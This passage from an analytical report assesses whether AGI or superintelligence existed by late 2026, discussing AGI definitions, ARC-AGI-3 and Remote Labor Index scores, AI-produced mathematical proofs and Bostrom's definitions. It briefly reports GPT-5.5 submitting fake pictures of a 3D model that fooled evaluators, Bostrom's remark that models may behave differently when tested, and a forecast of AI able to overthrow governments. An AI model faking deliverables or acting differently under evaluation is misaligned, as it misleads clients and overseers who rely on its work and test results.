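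Developers work around this by giving the model the whole history again each time, and they work around unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. That is too harsh a standard for a product, since a forgetful person can still keep appointments by using a diary. But resending the history gets expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated detail.

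*A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing all ten scores because the total can hide a severe weakness. A model with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. A geometric mean would penalise severe weaknesses, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie at zero because each has at least one score of zero.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability tested, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Many graduates can't evaluate an integral or spot the wrong note in a tune. An ordinary graduate would therefore probably score below 100%, and so less than 43 points above GPT-5, though the two would have very different strengths and weaknesses.

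Totals for later models are hard to find. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still used the 2025 scores. The leading models of late 2026 would almost certainly score much higher than 57%. They might still get zero for memory storage, depending on whether the grader counts notes that a harness saves and feeds back to the model. People rating a model will decide that differently from people rating a product.

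### Whether the scores share a common factor

Psychologists have an older meaning for "general intelligence". In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor contributes to performance on all of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines whether language models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others.

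He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because old models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped running the older ones. His main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and PhD-level science.

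His method, principal component analysis, puts the benchmarks on a common scale and finds the weighted average on which the models differ most. It then gives the share of all the variation in scores that this one average accounts for. With two benchmarks that have a positive correlation of *r*, the share is

(1 + *r*) / 2

If scores on two benchmarks are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the first factor accounts for 50% of the variance, the lowest possible share. If *r* is 0.8, the share is 90%. With five benchmarks the lowest possible share is 20%, and Krakauer found 90%. In human tests, the first factor usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

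Part of that 90% arises because newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks rise together over time, just as shoe size and vocabulary both increase as children grow up. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the score he would expect from each model's release date. The share fell to 77%, which is still high.

The "fall" in his title comes from comparing models released at about the same time. The common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to developers starting to specialise. Seven models is a very small sample, and he calls conclusions from such sparse data provisional. To check for chance, he shuffled the scores 10,000 times and counted how often random data produced a factor as strong as the real one. The first factor passed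 this test in every group he could check and a second factor never did, so the evidence for a common factor is much better than the evidence that it is breaking up.

Krakauer also removed the common factor from the scores. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with science, and school arithmetic with programming, but most other pairs now correlated negatively. He concludes that models gain strength in one area at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation probably comes from the calculation itself. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. That subtraction makes each model's remainders add up to zero, so some must be negative whenever others are positive. If the five remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

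Even if one common factor explained all the differences between models, each model could still be much better at some tasks than others. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 on planning events. The correlation is 1, but all three are bad at planning events. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, found a similar pattern when they estimated 18 abilities, including memory and social skills, for six AI systems. Scores varied more between abilities than between model families.

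So one number can rank language models fairly well without showing where they fall short of people. Krakauer's five benchmarks are also all written tests with answers a marker can check, and none of them would have picked up the score of zero for memory storage.

### Learning a game without instructions

François Chollet, the AI researcher who started the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks that scores on familiar tasks are the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can make a system skilled at those tasks with enough training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, counts a system as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can, as efficiently as they do. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's attempt to test this with video games that nobody has played before.

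The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shape the player controls or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that it is in a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy enough to act as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learned earlier. The designers avoided words, numbers, familiar symbols and anything that resembled an existing game.

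A model's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who completed that level:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a model that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

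The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, which is true only in the sense that some people can solve each one. Ten people tried each game, and designers could keep it if at least two of them finished every level. A typical person would not finish every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

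Leading models began far below that. In March 2026 the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September GPT-6 Astra had two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on a set of 55 games that the foundation keeps private, and people have argued since then about which one counts.

### Which of Astra's scores describes the product

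The two scores come from different harnesses. In the foundation's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

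| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |

With the adapter, Astra performed almost perfectly even at low effort. This suggests it could work out the games easily but struggled when it had to do so again after every move.

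The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some and let them see only a few of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Its designers had supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the higher score measured their intelligence as well as the model's.

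OpenAI's settings, by contrast, contain no advice about the games. In July the company examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and found that the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

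The opening summary of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the higher figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scores 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. The article is right about the two conditions, but its title overstates the harness's role. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, on games easier than the private ones. The adapter helped Astra use an ability that the older model mostly lacked.

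吴 (2026) offers a better reading in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*: 62.7% is closer to what the model can do by itself, and 99.9% to what the whole system can do. Even the lower score depends on a harness, since some software has to show the model the board and save its notes.

The 99.9% figure is more relevant for labelling the product, because customers use Astra with its reasoning kept and Bostrom's definitions apply to the whole system. It also allows a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only notes to go by would probably play worse too.

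The 62.7% score is still useful for comparing companies under identical conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It may also be a better guide to performance on very long jobs, in which an agent can't keep all its earlier reasoning and has to decide what to write down. If OpenAI's estimate for people is roughly right, even 62.7% is higher than the average tester's score.

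### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't succeed by trying everything. It tracked its position and planned ahead using notes in a shorthand it had made up, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It reports that people are still more efficient than brute-force methods, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works.

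This is strong evidence against one of the main doubts about language models. The foundation itself argued in a paper in the spring that they reason well only in subjects their training covers, and only where something can check their answers. But Astra learned games designed to make prior knowledge useless. There is some further evidence from a single case outside the benchmark, cited by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended.

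But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said when it launched the benchmark that a full score would not be proof, so it did not add this caveat after a machine had met the standard. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. In an employee's first month in a new job, by contrast, colleagues may give contradictory instructions, the goal may change halfway through, and a mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. The games also take a person only minutes, so they don't test learning over months.

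The scores also call for caution because a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them, and the test would then measure practice instead of new learning. The foundation suspects that something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmarks' numbering of colours in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention it. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of practice less useful but can't rule it out.

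Cost matters too, and Katja Grace warned that the term "human-level" doesn't specify it. Astra's 99.9% result cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize plans further benchmarks, including tests of open-ended innovation, and describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between AI and people. By that reasoning, the evidence for AGI would be that designers had tried hard and failed to find tasks that people learn easily and machines don't, so no single test could show that AGI has arrived.

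### Freelance projects

The third kind of test measures performance on work directly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects well enough to deliver to a client. Freelancers had already completed all 240 projects, many of them for paying clients. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

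An agent receives the same written brief and files as the freelancer. Three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The agent's score, which Mazeika and colleagues call the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

Evaluators gave each submission an overall verdict instead of using a checklist, because work can meet every item in a brief and still look amateurish. Most early failures were more obvious than that. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One common fault was delivering an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

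| Date | Best agent in the published results | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* announced the July figure, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it. The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. With about 240 projects, chance could shift Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% by about six points either way, so the model's lead is far too large to be luck.

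Part of the earlier rise came from better harnesses. 杨 reports that the July agents worked in pairs, with one playing a demanding client who opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. US export controls interrupted the test when it had attempted only 218 of the projects, but it would still have led with 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

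The organisers also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI ones, which overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself.

Mazeika and colleagues cite 94.4% agreement between evaluators as a sign that the human judgements are reliable, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because agents failed almost every project in 2025. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will be much more informative now that agents succeed on two projects in five, and the researchers expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

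The latest jump, from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of Fable, may also make progress look more sudden than it was. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on over 6,000 text tasks, and found that AI mostly improves steadily and across the board. A pass mark can turn steady improvement into a leap in the success rate. If clients accept work that rates 70 out of 100, and a quarter of an agent's projects rate between 65 and 69, then five more points on every project will raise its success rate by 25 percentage points.

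### What 41.3% means for a job

The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear. It contains almost nothing that resembles the job of a tutor or a project manager. A score of 41.3% therefore does not mean that an agent can do 41.3% of remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to accompany real usefulness, but consider the projects too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

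Counting projects can also overstate the performance of an agent that succeeds at the small ones. In 2025 Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be very useful if its failures are quick to spot. Evaluators took 11 minutes on average to judge the agent's work on a project that had taken a professional many hours. A client could try the agent on every project first and hire a person only for those it got wrong. Unlike the evaluators, though, the client would have no professional's version to compare the agent's work with.

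Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a small research group. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee, not even Fable 5.2, which could satisfy a freelancer's client on two projects in five. Both results fit a system that has become broad and is often good, but that an employer can't yet leave to work unsupervised.

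This is real progress towards passing Bostrom's professions test, which requires a machine to do most jobs at least as well as a typical human, but AI agents are still some way short. The best agent fails at more than half of the projects it is given, even though they were chosen to be self-contained.

### Gaps in Astra's record

A week after Astra's release, AGI Society responded to Brockman's and Huang's claims that AGI had arrived. It first noted that no generally accepted test of AGI exists, then compared the available results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The comparison includes the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks, Google DeepMind's grid of levels and current benchmarks.

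| Test | Evidence on Astra by 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very difficult mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Agents' Last Exam, complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench, business workflows | 41.4% |
| Turing's Imitation Game | Only results from earlier GPT models |
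| Lovelace Test | Only results from earlier GPT models |

Astra scored highest on the tests with the clearest rules. 吴 points out that its scores fell as the tasks became more like ordinary office work, with long procedures and vague goals. Percentages from different tests aren't strictly comparable, because one test may be harder than another, but the order of the scores matches the results of the freelance projects and Epoch AI's trial.

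The missing Imitation Game result hardly matters, since most judges had already taken GPT-4.5 for a person and nobody doubts that Astra can hold a conversation. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must originate something that its designers cannot explain. That was hard when programmers wrote every rule by hand. But nobody can trace most of what a large neural network produces back to its design, so the test may now be too easy to mean much.

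Other tests on the society's list would reveal more. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Astra could attempt this only if it had a robot to control. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test measures how many paid human jobs a machine could do. Astra's later score of 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index is a partial measure of this, covering freelance work at a computer.

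AGI Society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. The warning concerned a mathematical proof from a stronger OpenAI model than Astra, but it also applies to the autumn's two most striking scores. Astra scored 99.9% on unfamiliar games, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects, where Astra did half as well. Citing both scores as evidence that AGI exists combines the results of two products from rival companies.

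## Whether any current system is superintelligent

After Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) reported that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of superintelligence. Superintelligence would be a much bigger step than AGI. A system can be an AGI by matching people at most cognitive tasks, but Bostrom's superintelligence has to greatly exceed them in virtually all domains of interest.

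### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In the third chapter of his book, Bostrom describes three forms superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, the notes on that chapter from Katja Grace's reading group, compares the three forms to the ways a baker might be better: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

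Today's language models are fast. Genewein and colleagues point out that models can take in several books in seconds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs almost seven hours for a novel of 100,000 words, so a model that takes ten seconds is 2,400 times faster. Models write quickly too. Genewein and colleagues' list of feats from 2026 includes the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, which is at least about 25 lines a minute, day and night.

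But a speed superintelligence has to be able to do *all* that a person can do, and a few missing abilities cancel most of the benefit of speed. Suppose a machine can do a share *p* of a job, and does that share *s* times as fast as a person, who still has to do the rest. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If the machine does 80% of the job a thousand times faster, the whole job goes only about five times faster. Making the machine a million times faster barely improves on that. So the obstacle for current products is the work they can't do at any speed, such as learning a job over six months and remembering the lessons.

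Thousands of copies working together are a better candidate. Genewein and colleagues explain that a developer can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, start as many copies as the available computers will run, and halt them when the work is finished. No employer can do that with its best engineer. Copies are especially useful for problems that reward repeated attempts. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 copies succeeds is

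1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

About five of those 5,000 attempts will be right, and somebody has to find them. In mathematics, a proof checker can do that automatically, but no such program could pick out the five good business plans from 5,000. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are rarely independent.

Extra minds often add less than people expect, even when they differ from one another. The reading-group notes give the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which ten people would do only a bit faster than one. A commenter on the notes estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier problems. Both explanations give reason to doubt that a thousand times as many copies of a system would produce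 a thousand times the progress.

To count as a collective superintelligence, a group of agents would have to far outperform every human organisation in many fields, such as running a drug company or a city. In Epoch AI's trial, none of the six models met the standard for one employee of a small research group. Combining many such agents may well help, but there is no good evidence that it produces anything close to a collective superintelligence.

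That leaves quality superintelligence, which Bostrom associates with intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. There is at least a serious argument that some current systems have this form, because in 2026 AI settled mathematical questions that specialists had failed to settle for decades.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls a recent six-month period the craziest in the history of mathematics. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A month later it published 706 significant results at once, in a release mathematicians now call "The Drop".

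Also in October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described a proof that human experts had already worked through. One mathematician called the implications "staggering". The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that sets a looser limit on how far the number of primes can stray from the usual estimate.

The local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved it on 18 October and translated the proof into Lean the next day, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

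The invariant subspace problem concerns rules that turn each vector in a space into another vector. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the rule never moves anything out of, such as the axis of a spinning globe, whose points stay on the axis. The question was whether every rule of a certain well-behaved kind (a bounded linear operator) on an infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator without one. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) attributes the argument to an internal model and adds that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

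A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came surprisingly soon after Claude failed to find one. The hypothesis says that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the inputs for which it equals zero, lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), published on 10 August, describes how an employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy it, up from 41.6%. Anthropic didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Alpöge announced the proof 102 days after Anthropic's post.

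| Result | What found it | Can the public use that system? |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September | An internal OpenAI model, stronger than GPT-6 Astra | Not at the time |
| Local smoothing, October | OpenAI models | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge, working with Claude | The public can use Claude, but perhaps not the version he used |
| Invariant subspaces, December | An internal Anthropic model | No |

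The invariant subspace result could at most justify labelling a model inside Anthropic as superintelligent, not the Claude that customers can subscribe to.

### What kind of mathematician these systems are

Chen and colleagues' "superhuman" tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, and no system had met it as of February. The proofs of 2026 are the first results with a strong claim to do so. They are clearly breakthroughs, but it is harder to say whether they are revolutionary, because mathematicians value a problem like the Riemann hypothesis partly for the new ideas they expect a proof to need. Terence Tao said in March, in an interview Williams quotes, that solving it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams thinks the proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to judge whether it contains either.

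The tier is also easier to reach than its name suggests, since a few people, including Einstein, have made such revolutionary discoveries without being superintelligent.

The Riemann proof is a mixed case, because a person contributed to it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he started in an easier area of mathematics and steered the search towards another that might let him combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. On that account, Alpöge and Claude together achieved something neither had achieved alone, whereas customers who buy access to Claude do so without Alpöge's guidance.

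A human may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page proof he was writing, which they are still checking. If the proof is correct, the hypothesis was not beyond human ability even in practice, and Claude's part in the other proof is evidence that it is a very good mathematician, not that its mind is as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's.

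The length of Alpöge's proof is weak evidence for or against superintelligence. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first put it at over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000. Reading that many pages at 20 a day would take more than eight years. Alpöge expects most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary, so the fact that nobody can read it doesn't show that a higher intelligence produced it.

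The invariant subspace paper is better evidence of quality. Its argument takes only five pages, so the model found a short route that specialists had missed for decades, and no mathematician steered it for months as Alpöge had steered Claude. The brevity also counts against calling the model superintelligent in Bostrom's full sense, because a trained mathematician can follow the proof, while a chimpanzee can't follow any proof however patiently someone explains it. But finding an argument is usually much harder than following it, and a machine that repeatedly found arguments the best mathematicians couldn't would be far better than they are at an important part of mathematics.

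Experts' surprise is limited evidence that a system is superintelligent. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium problems, might come in 2050. Williams also reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of these problems by the end of the year. These predictions show that people underestimated the speed of progress, but not how far the systems have progressed outside mathematics.

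### Virtually all domains

A system with the mathematical ability shown in all four results combined would still not meet Bostrom's definition if it were ordinary at most other things. The public products are clearly ordinary or worse at many of them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects, so it doesn't match professionals at them, let alone greatly exceed them. The strongest language models play chess about as well as good club players, and probably none of them could organise a wedding.

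The internal models may be better at those things too, but anyone who calls a system superintelligent has to provide evidence across the other domains, and proofs can't provide it. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis "doesn't generalize very far beyond abstract domains like math and coding".

Counting branches of mathematics as separate domains can make the record look broader than it is. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, local smoothing to harmonic analysis, invariant subspaces to functional analysis and Navier–Stokes to the study of differential equations. A machine that was superhuman in every branch of mathematics and at nothing else would cover 5% of a list of 20 domains that included mathematics once. If the list split mathematics into 30 branches and left the other 19 domains whole, the same machine would cover 61%.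 The coarser list is fairer for Bostrom's purposes, because he was interested in what a machine could do in the world at large.

Bostrom's own book contains a story about the Riemann hypothesis. As Williams recounts it, someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and the AI turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to gain more power to work on the problem. Bostrom used the story to warn about badly chosen goals. The machine is superintelligent because it can overpower humanity and rebuild planets. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without any of those abilities, much as earlier programs succeeded at chess without the general intelligence that people had expected it to require.

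### Ten thousand experts for ten years

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein and colleagues published in June and revised in November, sets a much higher standard. A superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts, not just individuals, in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper illustrates the scale with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. A superintelligence must reliably do better than such groups in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

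The experts in this comparison can use only the technology of 2010, much as Bostrom's human baseline can use only the technology of 2014. Genewein and colleagues point out that without a fixed date, humans could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

A superintelligence by DeepMind's standard would have to do the intellectual work of a project like the Large Hadron Collider better than the people who did it, and within about a year. CERN built the collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, between 1998 and 2008 with the help of more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. The system would have to do comparably well at drug discovery, military strategy, economic policy and nearly everything else that large groups of experts work on.

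The Riemann proof might not even pass as a single task. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 200,000 years of labour. A generous estimate of 200 mathematicians working full time on the Riemann hypothesis, on average, throughout the 167 years since Riemann stated it gives 33,400 years, about a sixth as much, and they worked mostly alone or in small groups. So mathematicians' long failure to find a proof doesn't show that DeepMind's imaginary team would have failed. If Masullo's proof holds up, the team would very likely have succeeded, since it would need only one member as good as Masullo.

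No current system comes close to meeting this standard in every domain, and Genewein and colleagues don't suggest that one does. They say that AlphaFold and AlphaGo cannot be superintelligences because each is superhuman in only one domain. A language model that was superhuman only at mathematics would fail for the same reason, although it can at least attempt tasks in other domains.

Their standard is arguably too strict for everyday use. They acknowledge that a system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, without surpassing them, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, because nobody is an expert at everything. Such a system would fall between their AGI and their ASI. A machine that beat every individual expert at nearly everything would satisfy Bostrom's definition but could fail DeepMind's if a large research field still outperformed it. Someone who claims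 that superintelligence has arrived could therefore mean that a system is better than a person, better than the best person or better than an institution. No product on sale in December 2026 is better than the best people at virtually everything, so none meets either definition.

### "Narrow superintelligence"

Some people qualify the word "superintelligence" with a field. A timeline on Lean's website describes Aristotle, a system that the company Harmonic released in October 2025, as "a mathematical superintelligence". The phrase is appealing partly for commercial reasons, but it specifies the field, which is all Bostrom asks of such narrower terms.

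"Narrow superintelligence" is a more awkward term. It is a contradiction if "superintelligence" has Bostrom's full meaning, because a system can't be both superhuman at virtually everything and limited to a small range of tasks. If the word means only "superhuman at something", then Stockfish and a pocket calculator both qualify, which Wilks said the clause about many domains was there to prevent. Morris and colleagues' label "Superhuman Narrow AI" covers the same systems without the confusion.

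Still, people who worry about AI have a reasonable motive for using the phrase. They need a word for a general-purpose model that is mediocre at some tasks but better than any human at something dangerous. Calling such a model "not superintelligent" is correct but may sound reassuring. A model far better than any person at breaking into computers could do enormous harm even if it were mediocre at other tasks.

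Bostrom's book distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do now, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do by first building something else. Bostrom thought the three forms of superintelligence would have different direct reach but the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually create the others. A machine that was superhuman only at AI research might similarly have a broad indirect reach, if it could design a successor with the abilities it lacked. Williams notes that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable, so skill at one might carry over to the other, but adds that nobody knows for sure.

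Naming the ability, as in "superhuman at chess" or "better than any person at finding security flaws", is better than using the term "narrow superintelligence". Even "mathematical superintelligence" may overstate what the systems of 2026 can do. Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose which questions are worth asking, invent concepts and explain their results. There is much less evidence that AI exceeds the best people at these tasks than that it can prove theorems.

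### Bostrom's recent statements

Bostrom's remarks about current systems are easy to confuse with his predictions. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes comments he made to *The London Standard* in 2025. He said of progress in AI, "It's all happening now," and said the world appeared to be "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second remark implies that AGI has not yet been reached, though the first could suggest otherwise.

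Bostrom described existing models most clearly in an interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (February 2026). Asked which of his old beliefs he had become less confident about, he said he now knew that the period in which "pre-superintelligent AI systems are roughly human-level" and can converse in natural language would last at least several years. He was also struck by how much these systems resemble people. He therefore rated the systems of early 2026 as roughly human-level and below superintelligence, which is higher than many critics would rate them.

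That answer revises the railway image in his book, in which the train swooshes past human level without stopping. It implies that AI is at least passing through human level more slowly than the image suggested. However, "roughly human-level" is a loose phrase, and he gave no test that a particular product had passed. He also did not say that AGI has arrived.

He also told Gulan Media that leading models were "starting to become situationally aware and capable of strategic thinking". For example, they could work out that they might have reason to behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. This claim is also about existing models, but it concerns two particular abilities that a system can have without being superhuman at either.

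In the same interview, he forecast rapid developments and said that superintelligence was near enough to concern people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and asks when it would be best to go ahead. That question makes sense only if superintelligence doesn't exist yet. In the version he posted on a forum, he cautions that the analysis leaves out important factors, so it isn't his final view on the best date.

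All of that came before the major proofs of the autumn. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026), which appeared five days after Alpöge's announcement, still treats superintelligence as something that could eventually bring benefits. The article may not reflect Bostrom's response to the proof, and he could have changed his mind since February. But his definition would give him little reason to, because the proofs didn't show superhuman ability outside mathematics.

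Forecasters who expect superintelligence very soon also describe it as still to come. A week after the Riemann announcement, Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

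Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His forecast is about power, which is not quite how Bostrom defines superintelligence. A machine might defeat a government through hacking, persuasion and planning while still being worse than people at many other things, so it could meet Christiano's description before it met Bostrom's definition.

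## Why companies, contracts and laws dispute the labels

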